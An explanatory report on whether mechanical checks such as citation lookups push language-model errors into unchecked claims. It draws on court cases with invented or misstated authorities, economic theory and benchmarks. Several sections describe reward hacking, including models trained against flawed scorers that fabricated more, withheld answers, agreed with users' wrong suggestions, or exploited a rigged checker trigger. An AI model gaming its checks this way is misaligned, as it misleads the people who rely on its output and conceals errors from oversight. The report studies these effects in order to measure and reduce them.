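# Does mechanical checking of some claims push model errors into unchecked ones?

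## What a mechanical checker covers and where errors can go

A mechanical checker is a program that tests whether a piece of text or code has one defined property. It can look up a citation to see whether the source exists, compare a quotation with the original character by character, or run code against a set of tests. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text in which some claims are false. A program can check a few kinds of claim much faster than a person can, but the same text nearly always contains other claims that no program checks. Checking some claims might increase, reduce or have no effect on the number of errors in the unchecked ones.

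Here is a sentence that a model might write in a legal brief:

> In *Gideon v. Wainwright*, 372 U.S. 335 (1963), the Supreme Court called lawyers in criminal courts "necessities, not luxuries" and held that anyone too poor to hire a lawyer has a right to one in any lawsuit.

A model might cite *Gideon v. Wainwright*, 372 U.S. 335 (1963), quote the Supreme Court's opinion accurately, and then say the case gives poor people a right to a lawyer in disputes over rent or contracts. A resolver, a program that looks up citations, would pass this because the case does begin at page 335 of volume 372 of the official reports. A quote matcher would pass it too, because the quoted words appear in the opinion. But the claim about rent and contracts is wrong. Clarence Earl Gideon was tried in Florida for breaking into a poolroom, a felony, and the Court held that a state must give a lawyer to a poor defendant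 facing a criminal charge like that one. It did not extend the right to civil disputes. Only someone who reads the case, or already knows it, will catch the mistake.

Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the CourtListener database of court opinions, offers a free lookup that matches citations against more than 18 million on file. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) writes for the organisation that the lookup shows whether a case exists, but that someone still has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the point.

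### Filter or reward

People use checkers either as filters or as rewards. A filter checks finished output without changing the model that wrote it. For example, a law firm might run every citation in a draft through a lookup and remove the ones that fail. When a checker is used as a reward, it runs repeatedly during training, and its results change the model.

This second kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by letting it try things and scoring the results. In the older version for chatbots, the score came from a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the term RLVR for replacing the reward model with a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that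 most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

One step of it works like this. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the checker gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, then compares each answer with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a passing answer gets +1.73 and a failing one gets −0.58. Training makes the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less probable.

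That calculation uses only the checker's verdict. Suppose the checker tests only whether the cited case exists, and one of the two passing answers states the holding correctly while the other wrongly extends it to lawsuits over rent. Both get +1.73. RLVR therefore doesn't directly reward or penalize misstated holdings, but it can change how often they occur through their correlation with passing. Training makes them more frequent if they are more common among passing answers than failing ones, and less frequent if passing answers tend to be more careful.

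In an intermediate use, a program rejects each draft that fails the check and has the model write another until one passes. This doesn't change the model, but it still selects for any traits that tend to accompany passing.

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the measured reward while doing worse at the task the reward stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of behaviours in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, it can never score higher by doing strictly worse. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, though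 the owner would prefer the other two clean. Roughly, leaving things out of a reward is safe when everything omitted, combined, matters less than any single thing included.

Legal citation fails that condition badly, because a correct holding matters more to a court than a correct page number, and the resolver rewards the page number. Still, the definition concerns only what could happen. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can mix its actions at random in any proportion, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. Since nearly every pair is hackable in this sense, hackability doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

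### Four outcomes and a ratio

Suppose a model writes a document with 100 citations. Seventy are sound, 20 cite sources that don't exist, and 10 cite real sources that don't support what the document attributes to them. A resolver, which checks only whether each source exists, catches the 20 fabricated citations but passes the 10 that misrepresent their sources.

Suppose an editor deletes the 20 citations that failed the check. The ten misrepresentations remain. This outcome is filtering, in which the check removes errors of the kind it tests for and leaves the number of other errors unchanged. Misrepresentations rise from 33% of all errors to 100%, and from 10 in 100 citations to 10 in 80, although the model has made no new mistakes. Someone who looks only at the mix of errors might wrongly conclude that the model had begun to misread its sources.

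Now suppose every claim in the document needs a source, so deleting a fabricated citation doesn't help. The model replaces all 20 fabricated citations with real ones, but 15 of the replacements do not support the claim, which raises the number of misrepresentations to 25. This increase in unchecked errors, caused by the check itself, is displacement.

Checking can also reduce errors in unchecked claims, an effect this report calls spillover. The model may have to open a source to get a citation that resolves, and having the text may help it describe the source better. If all 20 replacements are sound and the model also corrects four of the original ten misrepresentations, six remain.

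The displacement ratio puts a number on the difference. It is the rise in unchecked errors divided by the fall in checked ones:

$$D = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}}}$$

| | Fabricated | Misrepresented | All errors | Misrepresented, share of errors | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 20 | 10 | 30 | 33% | – |
| Deletion (filtering) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
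| Replacement (displacement) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 0.75 |
| Opening the sources (spillover) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 100% | −0.2 |

The share of errors is 100% in all three cases with a check, so data on shares, however plentiful, cannot tell them apart.

At a ratio of 0.75, total errors still fall from 30 to 25, and they would rise only if the ratio passed 1. But some errors do more harm than others. A lookup exposes an invented case in seconds, while a misstated one can go unnoticed in a brief until someone reads the opinion. If a misrepresentation does more than 1.33 times the harm of a fabrication, the replacements have made this document worse. The 15 claims are as unsupported as they were when their sources were invented, but the problem is now harder to find.

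In the fourth outcome, false reassurance, the reader checks less carefully because the draft has passed a mechanical check. Suppose a partner at the firm used to open enough sources to catch six of the ten misrepresentations left in the document after the 20 fabrications were deleted. The draft now arrives with a note that every citation has passed a check, so the partner opens half as many sources and catches three. Seven misrepresentations reach the judge instead of four, although the displacement ratio is 0.

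### Why a check on one thing can cost another

The basic argument for displacement comes from the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

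In the two-task version of the model, a teacher chooses an amount of effort $t_1$ for basic skills, which the test measures, and $t_2$ for higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The two together cost the teacher $C(t_1, t_2)$, and the school pays a rate $\alpha$ per unit of measured performance. The teacher adds effort to the measured task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. On the unmeasured task the teacher does whatever comes willingly, up to the point where one more unit would be a burden. Write those two conditions as equations, differentiate them, and the effect of pay on the unmeasured task is

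$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = \frac{-C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}$$

The subscripts mark second derivatives. $C_{12}$ measures how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The denominator is positive because the model assumes that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the direction of the effect depends on the sign of $C_{12}$. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying for basic skills reduces effort on higher-order thinking. If it is zero, effort on the unmeasured task doesn't change, which corresponds to filtering. Each extra unit of measured effort changes unmeasured effort by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$, which is similar to the displacement ratio but counts effort instead of errors.

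That fraction also appears in the formula for the best rate of pay, which is the value of one more unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If substitution is strong enough, the best rate is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward finishing on time. In their model, the contractor divides a single supply of attention between tasks, and a bonus for punctuality shifts all of it away from courtesy, helpful advice and care over detail, which nobody can measure. A fixed wage works better, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. The equivalent for a model developer would be to keep the resolver as a filter and leave it out of the reward.

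This argument assumes that the worker responds to pay, does some unpaid work willingly to begin with, and finds each task harder as more effort goes into the other. Language models clearly respond to reward, but they don't get tired, so it is less clear what would link the tasks for them. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) propose that the link is computation. A model has a finite amount of it to spread over many dimensions of quality, and its training covers only some of them. In their analysis, every dimension gets weight from whatever the model has absorbed of the designer's real aims, but only covered dimensions get additional weight from the reward. They prove that effort on uncovered dimensions never exceeds the ideal level and usually falls short of it.

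That theorem doesn't quite prove displacement. It compares a system's allocation of effort with an ideal one, whereas displacement is a change from how the same system behaved before the check was added. A model can fall far below the ideal on misstated holdings both before and after. The axioms also fix the total effort, which settles much of the matter in advance, because more effort in one place then has to mean less in another. Whether real models face such a limit when they write a legal paragraph is an empirical question.

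Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a harsher conclusion by a different argument. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on one limited resource, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so its optimisation would not have settled.

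In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation feed wants advertising revenue, engagement, diversity and community well-being, and values their sum. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best split gives each a 5, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. A second theorem shows that the loss can grow without limit if the minimum amount is low enough and a further condition holds. That condition is met, for instance, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses.

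For citations, the result would mean that fully optimizing a reward for existence would reduce accuracy about holdings to its minimum. Training stops short of that limit because developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started, and they stop early. In one run reported in *Tulu 3*, training an 8-billion-parameter model on checkable mathematics and checkable instructions raised its score on grade-school maths problems from 84.3 to 87.6 and its overall average from 64.4 to 64.8. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 56.1 to 55.0, and its safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some runs that scored even higher on the checked skills tended to do worse elsewhere, and loosening the penalty typically lowered average scores. These results show a very weak form of the pattern the theorem would suggest, but they come from separate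 tests of separate skills, and none of the tests measures unchecked errors inside an answer that a checker has passed.

The other weak point is the assumption of a shared resource. The theorem applies only to a machine already at the limit of what is feasible, where any gain requires a loss elsewhere. A model that still makes many mistakes on both checked and unchecked claims may have room to improve on both at once.

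### When the same theory predicts fewer errors

If $C_{12}$ is negative, the effect changes sign. The tasks are then complements, so work on one makes the other easier, and pay for the measured task raises effort on the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to schools, arguing that the case for rewarding test results is stronger the more teaching basic skills helps with teaching higher-order thinking. Wang and Huang allow for something similar. In their analysis, when effort on a covered dimension also improves an uncovered one, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks but doesn't close. If the improvement is large enough, it counts as spillover when measured against the model's own starting point.

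So whether a check raises or lowers errors in unchecked claims depends on the easiest way to pass it. A model with a search tool can pass a resolver by finding the case and opening it, which gives it the text of the holding. A model writing from memory can pass the same resolver by naming a famous case on roughly the right subject, which takes no extra work and gives it no new information about what the case held.

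An experiment from October 2026 bears on this, although it used learned reward models, not mechanical checkers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, against two reward models that could not tell true statements from false ones. The Qwen-based reward model happened to favour confident detail, and the Llama-based one favoured a show of diligence, such as advice on where to look things up. The researchers then asked the trained models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

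Before this training, the two models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. These rates rose to 97% and 100% after training against the Qwen-based scorer and fell to 17% and 30% after training against the Llama-based scorer. But after training against the Llama-based scorer, the models also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and their correct answers on those questions fell from 41% to 21% and from 35% to 2%. The models also tended to agree with wrong answers that the user suggested. Neither scorer could detect this third kind of error, and its rate stayed within nine percentage points of where it began.

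Wang and colleagues conclude that errors a scorer merely misses persist, while the model learns to make errors that the scorer rewards. This is probably the best rule available for predicting whether checking will filter errors out or displace them. A resolver rewards misstated holdings only indirectly, whenever attaching some real case to a claim is easier than finding the right one. The effect also depends heavily on whether the model can learn to exploit the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when experimenters rigged a checker in controlled arithmetic tasks to accept any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

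In the same experiment, picking the best of up to 256 answers by score, without training, did not favour the formatting tricks that inflated a scorer's marks. Training did favour them, and by the end formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned reward in one pairing of model and scorer. So, other things equal, a checker is more likely to push errors into unchecked claims when it is used as a training reward than when it is used to filter answers.

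### Ecuador's tax notices

The cases with clear numbers involve people rather than models. Ecuador taxes companies on profit, so a firm can cut its tax bill by understating revenue or overstating costs. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority compared firms' reported revenue with records from their customers, banks and credit card companies, and for the first time on a large scale it notified firms that had reported less than the records showed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines what happened after almost 8,000 of these notices.

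Most firms ignored the notices. Between 11% and 19%, depending on the round, filed an amended return. In the two rounds where the notice gave the authority's own revenue figure, more than a third of the amending firms changed their reported revenue to exactly that figure. In the round where the notice left the figure out, 6% matched it. Firms that raised their reported revenue also reported 96 cents of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue. The average amending firm added $86,036 in revenue and $80,184 in costs, and paid $1,851 more in tax. If the amending firms had corrected only their revenue, the treasury would have gained about $23 million instead of about $2 million.

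The notices concerned past years, so firms could change only what they reported, not what they had earned or spent. Honest correction explains the figures poorly. Of the firms that got a notice, 28% had originally reported no revenue at all, which is an unlikely oversight. The line they raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", one of the hardest on a tax return to verify. Carrillo and colleagues still say only that at least some of the added costs are likely fake. They are right to be cautious, because some firms had earlier hidden real costs along with real revenue to look small, and those costs would surface now too. The 0.96 figure is therefore an upper limit on the displacement ratio.

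The study compared each firm's return before and after the notice, without a randomised control group. It used firms that received no notice as a placebo, and their figures showed no significant change over the same period.

Displacement is so strong here because the firm wants a particular bottom line, and reporting false costs achieves it as well as hiding revenue did. A language model has no taxes to reduce, but a legal brief that must cite an authority for every proposition creates a similar fixed demand, which a misrepresented case can meet as well as an invented one. If the model is free to drop the claim or say that it found no source, that demand disappears, and there is much less reason to expect displacement.

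### What a test has to count

A test of displacement has to count unchecked errors before and after the check is introduced, and compare the change with that in a group that never had the check. It needs counts because the unchecked share of errors also rises when the check simply filters out the errors it catches. The documents must also contain a similar number of claims, or the researcher must report how many each contains, because deletion raises the error rate per citation and saying less lowers the number of errors. For example, the models trained against the Llama-based scorer invented far less, but they also answered far less.

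The comparison group matters because developers seldom add a check without changing something else. They may also release a new model, write a new prompt or connect a search tool in the same month, and any of these can change the number of misstated holdings. If the checker is used in training, the right comparison is the same starting model, trained for as long on the same prompts but without the checker's reward. If it is used as a filter, the right comparison is the same drafts without filtering. Measuring false reassurance requires a separate trial in which readers receive identical documents with and without a notice that a check has passed.

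Counting errors in the unchecked claims also takes human labour, because no program tests them and someone has to read the sources, preferably without knowing which group a document came from. By the usual statistical standards, about 100 citations in each group are enough to detect an increase from 10 misrepresentations per 100 citations to 25. Detecting an increase from 10 to 12 takes about 3,800 citations in each group, and more if errors cluster within documents.

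## Court filings: invented cases and misstated holdings

Legal briefs are a good place to look for displacement, because they need an authority for nearly every point and opposing lawyers have a reason to check each one.

The first case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and one of his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief. Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan found that the lawyers had submitted court opinions that did not exist, with made-up quotations and citations. The volume and page given for one of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, lead to an unrelated decision, so anyone who looked it up would have seen the problem at once. Fortune (2023) reported a $5,000 fine.

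In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases in the brief, and that the few they did find did not support the points Mata's lawyers had cited them for. Nobody had run a citation check on the brief before it was filed, so checking cannot have caused those misstatements. Misstated cases appeared alongside invented ones from the start, so finding them in a later brief does not by itself show that checking shifted errors from one kind to the other.

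Federal courts have seen an alarming rise in invented material since *Mata*. Rodriguez (2026), who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, describes the case as a cautionary tale that should have deterred other lawyers.

### A corrected brief in Delaware

*Leiske v. Kidd* is more useful for studying displacement because it shows what happened to particular errors after they were pointed out. The case, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes, concerned advancement, the payment of a person's legal fees before the underlying lawsuit ends. Richard Rollo of the firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief for the plaintiffs on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day Rollo admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text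 and had not verified the citations before filing. He also filed a corrected brief.

Vice Chancellor Lori Will, the judge, wrote in her order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), that in correcting the brief counsel "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis." Her example is *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief still cited it for the principle that "fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve." That principle does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate money for someone's personal benefit.

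The defendants wrote to the court again to complain that the new brief treated the errors as typographical. Rollo replied on 29 January that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and accused the defendants of exploiting the mistakes for a "litigation advantage". He was right that *Perconti* was real, but the defendants were disputing his description of it.

Whether this counts as displacement depends on how researchers label the errors. A brief might attribute a quotation to a real case that contains neither the words nor the idea. The sentence is then both a false quotation and a misrepresentation of the case, and deleting the quotation marks fixes only the first error. If researchers give each sentence every label that fits, they will count one fewer false quotation and no new misrepresentation, which gives a displacement ratio of 0. If they allow only one label per sentence,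 they will count a false quotation before the change and a misrepresentation after it, which gives a ratio of 1. The first method is better because the brief makes the same false statement about the law in both versions.

The edit did make that statement harder to catch. An opponent can search an opinion for a quoted sentence in seconds. To show that an idea is missing, the opponent has to read the opinion, and the other side can always answer that the idea is there in different words. A quote matcher would reject the quoted version of the sentence but find nothing to test in the unquoted one.

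People made this correction after other people complained. No program scored the brief, and no model learned from the result. *Leiske* therefore shows how a false claim can survive when someone fixes the feature that drew the complaint without going back to the source. A model told to repair a failed quotation could likewise delete the quotation marks, since that takes less work than rewriting the argument, but this case is no evidence that models do so.

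Will ordered Rollo to say why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions, and whether he had personally read the opinions when he made the correction. She issued her decision on 13 November, and Delaware Courts' *All Courts Opinions and Orders* lists it as a letter opinion on the Rule 11 sanction. She fined Rollo $2,500, to be paid personally within 14 days, according to InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the opinion. She took into account that he had eventually accepted responsibility and already completed training in AI ethics. She did not sanction the firm, which had restricted unapproved AI tools, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and trained more than 200 employees before the brief was filed.

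Rollo knew more about these tools than most lawyers. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the search tool he used on the brief (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In July, Will had already written that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, much less on a program.

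### What Citation Lookup does

Free Law Project's Citation Lookup opens the case a citation points to. As Hicks explains, it handles one citation at a time, so a lawyer who pastes in a paragraph gets a result only for the first. A separate version for developers, launched in 2024, checks every citation in a brief at once and lists those with no match.

Besides misstated cases, Hicks lists two other kinds of mistake that the lookup can't catch. The first is citing a real case that a later court has overturned. Catching this requires a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated earlier ones. Commercial citators cost money, and Free Law Project is building a free one. The second is a weak argument, such as an unnecessary concession, and the only remedy Hicks offers is a lawyer who knows the client and the case. She cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even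 the strongest models sometimes conceded points they didn't need to, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

The lookup checks only whether a case exists, so it would have been little help with the *Perconti* passage in either version of the brief. It does show the user where to read the decision, which makes it easier to check whether the brief describes the decision accurately.

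Free Law Project also offers a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener while they work. This could produce spillover if the assistants open and use the opinions they find, but Hicks reports no measurements of whether they do.

### What courts ask filers to verify

Courts have responded mostly by requiring people to vouch for their citations. Several of the recent requirements cover whether the citations are accurate as well as whether the cited sources exist, though the wording varies.

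Rule 11, in both the federal courts and the Court of Chancery, is the oldest of these and does not mention AI. By signing a brief, a lawyer certifies after reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or, in the federal version, in a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote in *Mata*, and Will quoted in *Leiske*, that a fake opinion is not existing law. A holding that no court reached isn't existing law either. In a federal case from early 2026, described by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), five lawyers had signed papers drafted with ChatGPT. The judge found a violation because none of them had verified that the cases existed and stood for the propositions in the brief, a standard that covers both invented cases and misstated holdings.

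Delaware judges have also written requirements for individual litigants. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* (2025), Will found that a man representing himself had cited some authorities that did not support his points. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) reports that the court ordered him to disclose any use of generative AI in later filings and to confirm the "veracity" of all the legal authority he cited. "Veracity" could mean that a case exists, that the filing describes it accurately, or both. The required certificate also had to confirm that a person had reviewed the filing for accuracy and completeness, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders.

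A later order, in *Dorsey v. Jones* (2025), was more explicit. Magistrate Christian Wright required a litigant to confirm that each citation was accurate and, separately, that the authority "stands for the cited provision." A litigant who had only run the citations through a lookup tool could not honestly confirm the second point.

Florida's requirement is much broader because it applies to filings across the state's courts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to the court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited." "Accurately cited" could mean that the case name, volume and page are right, or that the case supports the point, and a busy lawyer has an incentive to choose the first reading.

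Courts probably check whether cited cases exist more than whether their holdings are stated correctly, even where the wording of the rules doesn't put existence first. A clerk can look up a brief's citations in minutes, but checking twenty holdings means reading twenty opinions. If courts check only that the cases exist, a lawyer can pass by deleting or replacing the citations that fail. Nobody has yet published a count of misstated holdings before and after any of these rules took effect, so nobody knows how often lawyers do this.

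### More than 2,000 decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the largest public record of these cases. His database had 116 entries from 12 countries on 25 May 2025, when Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote about it. By late December it had about 712, and roughly 90% of those decisions dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total reached 1,522 at the end of May 2026. Hicks reports that it had passed 2,000 by 17 November and that more than 800 of the decisions involved licensed lawyers.

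Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, but not mere allegations. In a few of these decisions, the use of AI was unconfirmed. Each entry can list several kinds of error, including fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented authority. The 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, dated 19 to 29 May, divide as follows.

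| Errors listed in the entry | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Fabricated material only | 12 |
| Fabricated and misrepresented | 21 |
| Fabricated and falsely quoted | 4 |
| All three | 5 |
| Falsely quoted only | 4 |
| Falsely quoted and misrepresented | 1 |
| Misrepresented only | 1 |
| No type given | 2 |

Fabrication appears in 42 of the 50 decisions, misrepresentation in 28 and false quotation in 14. The decisions cover only eleven days, so they can't show a trend. Of the 28 that list a misrepresentation, 26 also list a fabrication, which suggests that misrepresentations usually come to light in filings that also contain fabrications.

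The overlap also limits how much displacement could have occurred in these filings. In 24 of the 28, the fabricated material included case law, which a complete citation lookup should have flagged. Evidently nobody removed the invented cases before filing, so the misrepresentations in those 24 are very unlikely to be errors that remained after a citation check or replaced the ones it caught. A model developer might still have used a checker in training, but the database wouldn't show that.

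Lawyers have better research tools than self-represented parties, so more of them may have screened their citations. Misrepresentation appears in 13 of the 20 decisions involving lawyers (65%) and 15 of the 30 involving self-represented parties (50%). Chance could easily produce a gap that size in a sample this small, and even a reliable gap could come from judges reading lawyers' briefs more closely.

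### Why yearly shares would not settle it

If the share of decisions listing a misrepresentation rose every year, displacement could be the cause, but so could several other things. Newer versions of ChatGPT invent fewer citations than older ones, which alone would raise the share. Judges and opposing lawyers have also had three years to learn what to look for, and may now report misstatements they would once have missed or attributed to ordinary carelessness.

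Greater use of AI increases the number of errors of every kind. Hicks cites a survey by the legal news service Law360 in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A court that sees twice as many AI-drafted briefs will see more misstated holdings even if each brief is as accurate as before. Researchers can't separate this effect from any shift in errors caused by checking, because nobody knows how many AI-drafted briefs lawyers filed, how many citations those contained and how many of the citations someone had screened first.

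The biggest difficulty is that the database records only the errors courts notice, and invented cases are the easiest to notice. A judge who finds one also has good reason to read the rest of the brief with suspicion, which may expose other errors. The overlap in the May decisions fits that explanation, although careless drafting could also produce both kinds of error in the same brief.

This can badly distort the record, as an example with made-up detection rates shows. Each of 100 briefs contains one invented case and one misstated case. Courts notice the invented case in 80 briefs, read those briefs more closely, and find the misstated case in 48 of them. Nothing arouses suspicion in the other 20, so courts find the misstated case in only 10% of them, or two briefs. The database gains 82 decisions, 50 of which list a misrepresentation.

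Now every lawyer runs a lookup and deletes the invented case. All 100 misstated cases are still in the briefs, but the courts find only ten because there is no invented case to make them suspicious. The share of decisions listing a misrepresentation rises from 61% to 100%, which looks like displacement, while the number of recorded misrepresentations falls from 50 to 10, which looks like spillover. Both readings are wrong, because the lawyers have only filtered out the invented cases and the number of misstated ones hasn't changed.

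If the lawyers instead replace each invented case with a real one that doesn't support the point, the briefs contain 200 misstated cases, twice as many as before. With courts still detecting 10% of these, the number of recorded errors would fall from 50 to about 20 despite severe displacement. Neither the yearly shares nor the yearly counts in this kind of record can therefore show which outcome occurred.

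A court could get a much better answer by running a lookup on every brief filed in randomly chosen divisions and having lawyers correct any brief that failed. Researchers would then read the cases cited in a random sample of final briefs from all the divisions and count the misstated holdings. This count would not depend on which errors judges happen to notice, and the divisions without the lookup would serve as the comparison group.

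## How well automatic legal citation checkers catch each kind of error

Court records contain only the errors that someone noticed. To measure how many a checker misses, researchers need documents whose errors they already know, either from reading every answer themselves or from planting the errors. A checker's recall is the share of errors it catches. When recall is higher for one kind of error than for another, the second kind makes up a larger share of the missed errors than of all errors.

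### Legal research tools in 2024

By early 2024 the big legal publishers were selling AI research tools that they said avoided invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database of legal documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to three of these products and to GPT-4, then graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%.

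*AI on Trial* (Stanford HAI, 2024), the researchers' summary of their work, separates two kinds of hallucination. An incorrect answer describes the law wrongly or makes a factual error. A misgrounded answer describes the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. For example, an answer is misgrounded if it correctly says that a felony defendant has a right to a lawyer but cites a tax case.

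The 17–33% range combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often the tools misdescribed a real case, though they sometimes did. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real Virginia decision that another judge had written. It also presented one rule as good law while citing the case that had overruled it. A resolver would pass both citations because both cases exist. LexisNexis later said that it was promising hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection, so its promise covers roughly what a resolver checks.

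These figures are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the Stanford study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August. Two later public studies by the benchmarking company Vals AI did not repeat the Stanford measurement on the current Westlaw and Lexis products. The first, in February 2025, tested CoCounsel, but on tasks such as summarising documents. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes the second, an October 2025 study of legal research that compared other legal tools, including Alexi, and found that AI matched or beat lawyers on accuracy.

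*U.S. v. Farris*, decided by a federal appeals court in April 2026, offers a little evidence about the newer tools. It involved a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One would expect this pattern from a tool that prevents citations to nonexistent authorities but catches few other errors, though a single brief can't establish a rate.

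### Invented cases across eight versions of ChatGPT

General-purpose chatbots have a longer record. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The researchers wrote the prompts by working backwards from real court filings that contained invented cases, and looked up every resulting citation, more than 8,000 in total, in CourtListener and Westlaw.

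The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the mid-2024 GPT-4o models, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another. A model that correctly cited 100 real cases but misstated every holding would score 0%. The fall from 25% to 1.23% therefore does not show whether misstated holdings became more or less common.

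Two other trends make misstatements harder for people to find. Newer versions put more citations into each document and cite less famous cases. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the GPT-4o version with the most varied citations. Many lawyers know from memory what a landmark case held, but they have to read the opinion to check a claim about an obscure one.

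### Five planted errors

Unlike a resolver, a language model can open the cited opinion and try to judge whether it supports the claim. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts to measure how well models do this. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are one-sentence case summaries that language models wrote for an earlier study. The researchers checked each by hand and found 42 correct.

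They then ran several models as agents that could each search CourtListener and the web and read opinions over as many as 30 steps before deciding which passages were wrong. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model. The table gives recall for Claude Code and for GPT-5, which had the highest recall overall.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
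|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Cited a series of law reports that doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Joined the name of one real case to the citation of another | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the same opinion | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented case | Changed what the brief said the case held, or used a false summary | 83.2% | 66.4% |

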